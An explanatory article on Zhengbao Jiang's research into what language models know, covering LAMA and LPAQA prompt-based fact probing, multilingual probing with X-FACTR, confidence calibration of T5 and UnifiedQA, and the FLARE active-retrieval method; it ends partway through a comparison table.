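# Zhengbao Jiang on whether language models know when they know

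## Who is Zhengbao Jiang, and how can one find out what a language model knows?

Zhengbao Jiang is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He did his doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute, advised by Graham Neubig. Much of that research concerns the facts that language models hold and how people can retrieve them. His speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, lists his focus as "knowledge-intensive tasks", meaning question answering and reasoning that depend on facts about the world.

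dblp's *Zhengbao Jiang*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, lists papers from 2016 to 2024. The earliest are about web search; the papers with Neubig begin in 2019. Jun Araki and Haibo Ding of Bosch Research co-wrote several of these, and Bosch supported the work with a gift. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, reported research that he did mostly during an internship at Meta. He wrote all of these papers with others, so their claims belong to the groups and not to him alone.

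A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "Barack Obama was born in", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model and adding them to its input. Without retrieval, the model can use only its weights and the wording of the question.

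### The LAMA test

The only way to find out whether a language model holds a fact is to give it text and see which words it assigns high probability. It has no entries to look up, unlike a database, which returns an entry or nothing when queried in a fixed format.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test on this basis and named it LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. Each fact in it is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation the researchers wrote one sentence with two slots, for instance "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, left the object blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. A sentence of this kind is a cloze prompt. For a subject x and a prompt t, the model's answer is

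ŷ = argmax P(y′ | x, t),

the word y′ with the highest probability in the blank. If ŷ is the true object, the model counts as knowing the fact.

This is a weak sense of "know", as Petroni and colleagues acknowledged. They warned that a model can answer correctly because it has learned which words tend to occur together, without anything one would call understanding.

The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Every object is a single token, because generating longer answers would have required the researchers to make many extra choices. The best model in their study was BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters and got 31.1% of these facts right, while BERT-large, three times the size, got 32.3%. BERT-base did much better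 on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (68.0%) than on relations where a subject can have several objects, such as "shares a border with" (24.7%).

### Why a failed prompt proves little

BERT-base may hold more of the facts than its score of 31.1% suggests. Petroni and colleagues had already found that some wordings worked better than others for some relations, and they called their scores a lower bound. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound.

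Their reasoning starts with how a model learns a fact. Suppose the training text contained "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", and the test prompt is "Barack Obama was born in _". If the model fails, it may not know the fact, or it may know it but need a different prompt to produce it. They take success, however, to show that the model knows the fact. The share of facts that any one prompt elicits is therefore a lower bound on the share the model knows, and a better prompt gives a tighter bound. The assumption about success is the weak point of this argument, and critics later challenged it.

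The paper's opening example is DirectX, a Microsoft product. With the hand-written prompt "DirectX is developed by _", BERT ranked Intel first, with a log probability of −1.06 (about 35%), and Microsoft second with −2.21 (about 11%). With "_ released the DirectX", Microsoft came first at about 17%. With "DirectX is created by _", Microsoft came first again, at about 11%, just ahead of Intel at 10%.

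In the last result, replacing "developed" with "created" barely changed Microsoft's probability but lowered Intel's from 35% to 10%. LAMA scores only the top-ranked word, so a fact can go from "not known" to "known" without the model assigning the correct answer a higher probability.

### Mining, paraphrasing and weighting prompts

Jiang and colleagues generated new prompts in two ways. The first was to search Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, assuming that such sentences usually express the relation between them. In the simplest case, the words between the two names become the prompt, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where only "is" stands between the names. For such sentences, the researchers used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to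 find the shortest grammatical path between the names. They then took the phrase that the path spans, which here gives "capital of x is y". They discarded prompts longer than ten words and those made up only of function words or punctuation, such as "x, y", and kept the 40 most frequent for each relation.

The other way was back-translation. A translation system turned an English prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones. The researchers then ranked the 49 results by the probability of the whole round trip. This method can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y". Paraphrases stay closer to the original meaning than mined prompts do, but they vary less.

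To choose among the candidates, the researchers collected a separate training set of Wikidata facts that shared no subject-object pairs with the test, and measured how often each prompt gave the right object. The simplest policy is to use the single best prompt, and another is to average the log probabilities from the best few. In the DirectX example, an equal average over the three prompts gives Microsoft −2.07. Intel was not among the top five words for the second prompt, so its log probability there was at most −3.19 and its average at most −2.18. The average therefore ranks Microsoft above Intel, although the hand-written prompt alone gets the answer wrong. This happens because averaging logarithms heavily penalises a word that any one prompt makes very unlikely.

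The most elaborate policy gives each prompt its own weight and tunes the weights separately for each relation to maximize the probability of the correct objects in the training set. The table shows the best result for each policy, in percent. The last row shows how often at least one prompt succeeds.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, macro | BERT-large, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest object | 22.0 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
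| Hand-written prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| Best single prompt | 34.1 | 39.4 | 22.8 | 28.1 |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6 | 43.9 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Any prompt succeeds | 52.6 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

In the first row, a rule that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation still scores 22.0%, because some relations are very lopsided. For example, more than half of the people in the native-language set speak French. Jiang and colleagues therefore also gave a macro-averaged score, which calculates accuracy for each distinct object and then averages over objects, so that "French" counts no more than a language with a single speaker in the data. On that score the rule drops to 2.2%, while BERT-base with hand-written prompts gets 22.8%, so the model is clearly doing more than naming the most common object.

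The new prompts help less on the macro-averaged scores. For BERT-base, the best single prompt brings no improvement, and the ensemble's gain falls from 8.5 points to 3.8. This is partly because the researchers tuned the weights on individual facts, which, as they acknowledged, favours common objects.

The 52.6% in the last row is the highest score BERT could get with this set of prompts, but it is a poor estimate of what BERT knows. BERT is counted as knowing a fact if any of about forty prompts produces the right word, and nobody could tell which prompt to trust without already having the answer. A model that answers "French" to one wording and "German" to another would be marked correct for both French speakers and German speakers.

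Small changes in wording had large effects. "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion", and replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" added 23 points. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models hold more knowledge than earlier tests had shown and are very sensitive to how prompts are worded. Rewording affects a model's confidence as well as its answers. They released their prompts as the LM Prompt And Query Archive (LPAQA), which later researchers used for comparison.

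### Recalling facts or learning them

The prompts in LPAQA depend partly on the training facts, so they may contain information about which answers are likely. If they do, a right answer may come from the prompt and not from the model, which weakens the premise that success shows what the model knows.

The training and test sets share no facts, but Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that they share patterns. Without using a language model, they fitted two very simple statistical models to Wikidata training facts of the same kind. One always named the most common object from the training facts and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

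Zhong and colleagues tested whether a prompt could exploit such patterns too, using their own prompt-search method, OptiPrompt. Instead of searching for words, it adjusts vectors, the lists of numbers a model receives as input, until the model gets the training facts right. It scored 48.6% on BERT-base. They then ran it on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which holds no facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers, mostly by making the network output the most common object.

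LPAQA's prompts pushed BERT towards the most common object less often than those of OptiPrompt or AutoPrompt, which searches for strings of tokens. But some LPAQA prompts still suggest an answer before a subject is filled in. Zhong and colleagues point out that the top prompts for occupation include "_ and actors x". The weights that Jiang's group published contain an even plainer example. For religion, the prompt with the second-highest weight in the mined ensemble is "y tirthankara x", and a tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism.

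To see how much this matters, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into two sets. The "easy" set contained the 10,546 facts that at least one of three models could predict after fitting to the training facts. These models were the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT stripped of some of its learned weights, and a BERT stripped of all of them. The other 23,493 facts formed the "hard" set.

| Accuracy (%) | Hand-written prompts | LPAQA, single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
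|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard facts | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

LPAQA beats hand-written prompts by 5.5 points on the easy facts and 1.3 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement is on facts where an outside pattern could explain it. These figures are for the version with one prompt per relation, not the ensemble that scored 39.6%. The ensemble has about forty adjustable weights for every relation, so it could pick up more patterns, and its small gain on the macro score is what one would expect if it did.

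This does not refute the original argument. BERT may also hold facts that a crude classifier can guess, so some of the gain on easy facts may be real recall. OptiPrompt also beat the hand-written prompts by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence in either paper that BERT held facts the first prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues caution, however, that "hard" facts may follow patterns their three models were too simple to find.

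A higher score does not necessarily mean that the model knows more. A score is a lower bound on the model's knowledge only to the extent that the prompt carries no information about the answer. Even hand-written prompts do not fully meet that condition, because they include the subject's name, which can hint at the answer. On LAMA-UHN, a version of the test without the subjects whose names help one guess, BERT-base scored 21.8% with hand-written prompts, less than the 23.8% for always naming the most common object. With LPAQA's single prompts, it scored 28.7%.

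### The same fact in another language

If wording matters within English, the choice of language should matter even more. LAMA couldn't be used to test this because it was only in English. It also allowed only single-token answers, which excluded "United States" and most other names. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) removed both limits in *X-FACTR*. Their benchmark covers 23 languages from 11 families, including English, Chinese, Yoruba and Ilokano, with up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations. They wrote the prompts by hand and added grammatical instructions because, for example, the Russian for "was born" changes with the subject's gender.

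Longer answers are harder to test because BERT only fills the blanks it is given, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens the answer has. The researchers had the model try one blank, then two, and so on up to five or ten, and kept the answer with the highest total log probability.

Accuracy was under 15% even in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Spanish, and under 5% in some with little, such as Marathi and Yoruba. Some of this reflects difficulty producing answers rather than missing facts. When the researchers gave the model the right number of blanks, accuracy rose by an average of 75% in relative terms, though it stayed below 20%. A more careful way of filling the blanks raised multilingual BERT's score on longer English answers from 5.6% to 11.1%, but cut its score on single-token answers from 22.4% to 9.3%. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in _",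 the simple method gave "Spanish" and the careful one gave "his own words". The model assigned a higher probability to the second answer, which makes a natural sentence but doesn't name the language.

The model also got different facts right in different languages. Of the facts it got right in at least one language, it got half right in only one, and 3% in more than five. English and Dutch, the closest pair, had only 34% of their correct answers in common. The benchmark may account for part of this, since some names have no translation in some of the languages.

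Jiang and colleagues illustrate the point with a Chinese messaging program. Multilingual BERT completed "Tencent QQ is developed by _" with "QQ" in English, but correctly gave the Chinese name of Tencent when the prompt was in Chinese. They suggest that the company comes up more often in the Chinese training text. That is plausible, but the prompt contains the answer in both languages, so the model may have copied the right half of the name in Chinese and the wrong half in English. Jiang and colleagues also observed that facts recalled in many languages tend to be ones where the subject's name contains the answer.

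They then tried to transfer facts between languages by fine-tuning on code-switched text, which mixes two languages in one sentence. They took Wikipedia sentences in English and in French, Russian or Greek, and in 30% of cases replaced the names with their equivalents in the other language, so that "Obama" might appear in Greek letters in an English sentence. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on ordinary sentences.

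With Greek prompts, the original model scored 4.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary text raised this to 11.5%, while fine-tuning on mixed text raised it to only 9.3%. When the researchers also accepted answers in English, the order reversed, with 12.7% for ordinary text and 18.4% for mixed text. French and Russian showed the same reversal. Asked in Greek what category theory is part of, the model fine-tuned on mixed text answered "mathematics" in English. Fine-tuning on mixed text therefore helped the model answer more Greek questions correctly, but often in English. The gain over the original model should also be given less weight, because the fine-tuning sentences mentioned the names in the benchmark.

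BERT is small by present standards, and its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But larger models can also absorb a text without being able to answer many questions about it. In work from his Meta internship, Jiang and colleagues trained the much larger Llama-2 7B on new documents until it could predict almost every token in them. It still answered only 27.6% of questions about their contents correctly, while the original model answered 72.2% when given the relevant document.

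## Do a language model's probabilities show when it knows the answer?

A language model always ranks some answer first, even if it hasn't learned the fact. BERT gave its wrong answer about DirectX, "Intel", a probability of about 35%. If that were the answer's actual chance of being right, a user would know to check it. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether such probabilities match how often the answers are right. For the models of the time, their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They then tried six remedies.

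### Confidence and calibration error

The models in this study write an answer token by token. The probability of a whole answer Y to a question X is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × …

Such products are often tiny, and they shrink as answers get longer. The researchers therefore took a list of candidate answers, calculated the probability of each, and divided by the total:

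P_N(Y | X) = P(Y | X) / Σ P(Y′ | X), summed over all candidates Y′.

This normalized probability is the model's confidence in a candidate. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the total is 0.04 and the first has a confidence of 0.50. The candidate with the highest confidence counts as the model's answer. The confidences add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong, so each one only measures how probable a candidate is relative to the others.

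A model is perfectly calibrated if answers with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time, for every p from 0 to 1:

P(Ŷ = Y | P_N(Ŷ | X) = p) = p,

where Ŷ is the model's answer and Y the true one. No finite test can check this for every p, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an approximation that sorts answers into M bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues took their version from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who had applied it to image and document classifiers:

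ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M.

Here n is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of them are right. The other forty have a confidence of 0.10, and 15% of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

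A lower ECE doesn't always mean more useful confidence. In this example, 54 of the 100 answers are right. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.54 would have an ECE of 0, but nobody could use its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The model with an ECE of 0.11 is more helpful, because its high-confidence answers are right far more often than its low-confidence ones.

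### The test of T5 and UnifiedQA

The main model was T5, the largest publicly available language model at the time. It was trained to restore missing pieces of web text. UnifiedQA is T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets, all converted to one text format. Most experiments used versions with 3 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models in the same way, BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion), to see whether the results held outside the T5 family.

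Some of the questions were multiple-choice. For these, the input listed the options, and the researchers calculated the probability of each option's text. Others were extractive, meaning the answer is a stretch of words in a given passage. A passage has too many stretches to score them all, so the researchers took the ten most probable first tokens, scored the continuations up to a certain length, and kept the five highest-scoring ones as candidates.

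Jiang and his colleagues calibrated the models on one group of datasets and tested them on another, because a method can look good on the data used to tune it. For multiple-choice questions, they calibrated on seven datasets, mostly about science and common sense. The main test set covered science, stories, social situations and English comprehension. A separate, much harder test covered a wide range of subjects.

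On the main set, UnifiedQA got 76.9% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.095. On the harder set, it got 43.7% right, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1, including many for wrong answers. One question asked whether oxygen and sugar are the products of cell division, digestion, photosynthesis or respiration. UnifiedQA chose respiration with a confidence of 1.00 and gave photosynthesis, the correct answer, 0.00.

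### Why 0.095 is worse than it looks

UnifiedQA's ECE of 0.095 is within the range of 0.04 to 0.10 that Guo and colleagues found for most of their classifiers, but the two figures measure different things. Guo and colleagues used only the confidence of the chosen answer, while Jiang and colleagues included every candidate answer, even those the model had rejected.

For example, suppose that each question has four options, and that a model always gives one of them a confidence of 0.90, splits the rest equally among the others, and is right 70% of the time. The ECE over its chosen answers is 0.20. Each rejected option has a confidence of 0.033 and is right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. Three quarters of the candidates are rejected options, so the ECE over all candidates is ¼ × 0.20 + ¾ × 0.067 = 0.10, half the ECE over chosen answers. With K options, this pattern makes the all-candidate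 ECE 2/K times the chosen-answer ECE.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, say that the convention is to score only the top answer, and that this gives a larger ECE. If UnifiedQA's errors followed the pattern above, its ECE scored this way would be about 0.19, well outside the usual range for Guo's classifiers. On four-option questions, a model that was right 76.9% of the time and gave every answer it chose a confidence of 1 would have an all-candidate ECE of 0.116. UnifiedQA's 0.095 isn't much better, so the "emphatic no" is fair.

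One reason to count every candidate is that a doctor may care about the second or third most likely disease, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. But they also warn that many tiny probabilities for wrong answers can distort the score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports ECE both ways. When a paper gives only one figure, readers have to check which kind it is before comparing it with another paper's.

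### How the remedies work

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer among all possible texts, without comparing it with the wrong options. It also tends to favour short answers and common words. Jiang and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning that do compare the candidates. The softmax version minimizes the loss

L = −log P_N(Y | X),

where Y is the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 if the model's confidence in the correct answer is 0.50, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over many similar questions, the average loss is lowest when the confidence in each answer equals the share of the time it is right.

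The margin version asks only that the correct answer lead each wrong one by a fixed amount δ in log probability:

L = Σ max(0, δ + log P(Y′ | X) − log P(Y | X)), summed over the wrong candidates Y′.

Jiang and colleagues chose the margin loss because support vector machines, an older kind of classifier with a similar objective, give reasonable probabilities after rescaling. The margin loss may also help because it stops at zero once the correct answer's lead is large enough. The softmax loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 1, and Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence in image classifiers to this kind of loss.

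Temperature scaling changes the confidences without changing the model. It divides the log probability of each candidate by a number T, the temperature, before normalizing, so each new confidence is proportional to P(Y | X)^(1/T). If two candidates have confidences of 0.90 and 0.10, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, giving 3 to 1, or confidences of 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers picked the T that gave the lowest log loss on the calibration datasets.

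Temperature scaling works if a model is overconfident to a similar degree on most questions. Because it fits only one number, it is unlikely to fit chance patterns in the calibration data. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. It never changes the order of the candidates, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the log probabilities has this property.

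Temperature scaling could not have corrected the photosynthesis answer, because respiration would still have come first. Fine-tuning did correct it, giving photosynthesis 0.83 and respiration 0.14. The paper presents this as an example of calibration, but the example mainly shows the model changing its answer. Overall, margin fine-tuning left accuracy at 76.9%, so the model must have lost about as many right answers as it gained.

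The decision trees can adjust confidence more flexibly than a temperature, which applies the same rule to every question. They use the model's original confidence along with other information, such as how evenly the model spreads its confidence, how probable the question's wording is under the model, and how long the question and answer are. An unusual question may be unlike anything in the training text, and the trees can learn to lower confidence in such cases.

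The last two remedies change the text the model scores. A model assigns probability to a string of words, not to a meaning, so its confidence in an answer depends on the wording, as its recall of facts does. When asked to describe someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the model gave the correct option "devoted" a probability of 0.04, but it gave "dedicated" 0.94 when the researchers swapped that word in. They therefore paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into German and back, then added up the probabilities of the five most frequent paraphrases.

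The other text-based fix was retrieval. For each question, the researchers added the first three sentences of the most relevant Wikipedia article to the input, so that the model had more evidence for both its answer and its confidence.

### What the remedies achieved

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Each row that starts with a plus sign adds a remedy to the margin-fine-tuned model in the multiple-choice columns and to the original UnifiedQA in the extractive column. The combination uses temperature scaling, paraphrases and evidence.

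| | Accuracy, main set | ECE, main set | ECE, harder set | ECE, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.166 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Softmax fine-tuning | 0.767 | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| + temperature | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| + decision trees | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| + paraphrases | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
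| + evidence | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.110 |
| + combination | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

The combination cut ECE on the main set from 0.095 to 0.044. Margin fine-tuning and temperature scaling accounted for most of this, together reaching 0.049. Adding paraphrases and evidence lowered ECE by another 0.005, but accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.748. The evidence probably caused this drop, since it lowered accuracy to 0.744 on its own. The opening of a Wikipedia article may be a distraction in a question about a story or a social situation. Jiang and colleagues write that their methods improve calibration without sacrificing accuracy, which is true of temperature scaling but not of the combination.

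On the harder set, temperature scaling alone did slightly better than the combination (0.075 against 0.079). It also did better with BART and GPT-2 on the main set, by even smaller amounts. Fine-tuning one of these models with the margin loss and fitting a temperature could therefore have improved its confidence estimates without the other steps.

### The larger model

The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was better calibrated than the 3-billion one. Before any remedy, the larger model's ECE was 0.067 on the main set and 0.175 on the harder one. Combining the remedies lowered these to 0.032 and 0.085.

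Guo and colleagues had found the opposite with image classifiers. On one set of pictures, a 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had 16.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference. A large image network can learn to classify nearly all its training pictures correctly. After that, it can reduce its loss only by becoming more confident. Language models train on so much text that they are less likely to reach that point.

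The larger model's advantage comes partly from being right more often. A model with a confidence of 1 in every answer would also improve its ECE if its accuracy rose. On four-option questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.6%, which would by itself lower ECE by about 0.024, and the actual improvement was 0.028. On the harder set, accuracy would account for only about 0.021 of a 0.047 improvement, so there the larger model's confidence was a better guide. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but Kadavath and colleagues later found one in the same direction across four sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

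### What a low ECE can hide

An ECE over all candidates can also hide severe underconfidence. At a very high temperature, every option in a four-option question gets a confidence close to 0.25. Exactly one option in four is right, so the ECE falls to about zero, even for a model whose top choice is right 76.9% of the time. Over chosen answers alone, the ECE would be 0.52. Jiang and colleagues avoided this extreme by choosing the temperature with log loss, which penalizes low confidence in the right answer. Their combined method still overcorrected, turning the original UnifiedQA's overconfidence in its high-confidence answers into underconfidence.

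The chosen-answer ECE can mislead too. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tested a system that finds passages and extracts answers from them. On one dataset, where about a quarter of its answers were right, temperature scaling moved every confidence to between 0.1 and 0.5. The ECE fell sharply, but right and wrong answers now had similar confidences.

Si and colleagues proposed a different measure, MacroCE. It averages how far the confidence is from 1 on right answers and from 0 on wrong answers, and gives the two averages equal weight. On questions like the ones used for calibration, temperature scaling cut the system's ECE from 0.271 to 0.040, but its MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425. This is a fair criticism of ECE, though MacroCE isn't a pure measure of calibration either, because a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on it when the questions are hard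 and the model's uncertainty is justified.

Jiang and colleagues reported only accuracy and ECE, so their results don't show whether the remedies made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. Researchers still use temperature scaling, but some now report more than these two measures. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) adds AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

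### From one kind of question to another

The overshoot came from a temperature that was too high for the test questions. The best temperature for the combined method was 1.35 on the calibration datasets. When the researchers fitted it on the test datasets instead, it was 1.13, and confidence then matched accuracy almost perfectly. With two candidate answers, a temperature of 1.35 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.84, while 1.13 lowers it to 0.87.

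A likely reason is that UnifiedQA was worse calibrated on the calibration datasets, with an ECE of 0.133, and so needed a stronger correction. That stronger correction may also explain why temperature scaling helped so much on the harder set, where the model was even more overconfident. Nobody can find the ideal temperature without having the answers to some of the new questions.

Kadavath and colleagues later found that a single temperature, 2.5, largely repaired the calibration of a model fine-tuned on human preferences on three tests. But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, and they retrain the model to be less certain. A shared temperature can work only if the model is about equally overconfident on each dataset.

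Extractive questions were harder to calibrate. The best remedy, the decision trees, only lowered ECE from 0.114 to 0.103. Jiang and colleagues think the automatically chosen candidates were harder to calibrate than options written by people. In one example, the candidates included both "public official" and "public officials", and both "head of government" and "head of government of a country". Such candidates mean nearly the same thing but split the probability between them.

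Jiang and colleagues left out free-form questions, where the model can write anything, because they could not find a good way to score correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. This is a serious gap, because people seldom give a language model a list of possible answers. Even when the options were listed, Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were worse calibrated when they had to write out the chosen option than when they only had to give its letter.

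For free-form answers, Jin and colleagues use a newer method. They have the model answer the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share of answers in each group as the model's confidence. This method doesn't need a list of candidate answers, but it does need many answers to each question and a reliable way to judge whether two of them agree. Jiang's later work on retrieval instead uses the probabilities of single tokens, and looks something up when one is low.

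## How can a model get facts it does not have?

A model that lacks a fact can look it up, or its developers can train it on text that contains the fact. Jiang worked on both. Usually, the model searches once, before it starts writing, with the user's question as the query. This often fails when the question doesn't name what the model needs. A search for "Why did the founder of Versus die?" may find pages about Versus but none about the death of its founder, Gianni Versace. Searching more often takes more time, and irrelevant documents can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to have a model search while it writes, but only when it is unsure.

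### The FLARE loop

Their method is called FLARE, for Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation. It first searches with the user's question, and the model uses the results to write its opening sentence. After that, FLARE repeats these steps:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. The system checks the probability of each token in the draft. If every token reaches a threshold θ, it keeps the sentence and returns to step 1.
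3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query.
4. It puts the documents it finds in front of the user's question, and the model writes the sentence again. The system keeps this version without checking it.

With θ at 0 the system never searches, and with θ at 1 it searches for practically every sentence.

Suppose the draft is "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with the whole sentence could bring up pages about the wrong university. If the university's name has a low probability, FLARE can either delete every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, and search with the rest, "Joe Biden attended", or have another model write a question whose answer would be the doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two kinds of query worked about equally well.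 Neither helps if the model gives "University of Pennsylvania" a high probability, because FLARE then keeps the sentence.

### What helped in the original tests

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that they could use but not retrain. They used at most 500 examples from each dataset. The gains were largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts, like the one about Versus. The table shows exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

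| Method on 2WikiMultihopQA | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 |
| One retrieval, using the question | 39.4 |
| Every sentence, using the previous sentence | 39.0 |
| The model writes its own search requests | 42.4 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 |
| Every sentence, using the full draft of the next one | 48.8 |
| FLARE | 51.0 |

In question decomposition, the model breaks the question into smaller ones and runs a search for each. Both methods put worked examples in the prompt, but question decomposition also requires people to write the smaller questions into those examples.

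Most of FLARE's advantage comes from what it searches for rather than when it searches. Using the next sentence as the query instead of the previous one raised the score by 9.8 points when both versions searched at every sentence. Masking doubtful words in the query added another 2.2 points. When the researchers varied the confidence threshold θ, accuracy levelled off once the system searched for about 60% of sentences. So on this dataset, skipping the confident sentences reduced the number of searches but did not make the answers more accurate.

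StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", is a better test of whether the model should sometimes skip searching. Accuracy was 72.9% without retrieval, 68.6% with a single retrieval, and 77.3% with FLARE. It fell when the system searched for more than half the sentences, so being selective did help here. But the researchers used only 229 questions, and FLARE's lead over no retrieval was about ten questions.

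FLARE's gains were smaller on long answers to ambiguous questions (41.3%, against 40.0% with one retrieval) and on summaries. It brought no significant gains on two other datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia replies average about 20 tokens and may not need several searches. ELI5's open-ended questions are hard to grade, and a single retrieval did not help much there either.

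FLARE also takes more computation than retrieving once. It ran searches for 30% to 60% of sentences on average, depending on the task, and each search requires running the model again on a new input.

### Does a low probability mean the model doesn't know?

FLARE assumes that a low probability often signals missing knowledge. To justify this, Jiang and colleagues write that language models "tend to be well-calibrated" and cite Jiang's own calibration study, which found that models were poorly calibrated unless corrected. They also cite Kadavath and colleagues, whose results on larger models support the claim better.

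FLARE doesn't need calibration, because it only compares each probability with a threshold. Suppose a model gives every correct name a probability of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. The model is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 would catch every mistake. FLARE needs wrong tokens to have lower probabilities than right ones, so the order of the probabilities matters, not their values. Calibration alone would not be enough, since a perfectly calibrated model can give every answer the same confidence, which would not indicate when to search.

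If a method relies on order alone, nobody knows in advance where to put the threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, using 0.8 for most but 0.4 for StrategyQA.

A model can even give a lower probability to a fact it has than to one it lacks, because a token's probability also falls when the sentence could be phrased in several ways. This especially affects FLARE, which searches if even one token in a sentence falls below its probability threshold. If each token in a 20-token sentence had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, 64% of sentences would trigger a search. The opposite error, high confidence in a wrong answer, is worse for the user. No threshold could have caught UnifiedQA's mistake about photosynthesis, because the model was fully confident in its answer.

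### Tests against simpler triggers

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the simplest uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It averages the entropy over the answer and searches once if the average is high.

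In the table, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The last two columns give the AUROC for distinguishing questions the model can answer unaided from those it can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | No retrieval (%) | One retrieval (%) | FLARE (%) | Mean entropy (%) | AUROC, FLARE | AUROC, mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
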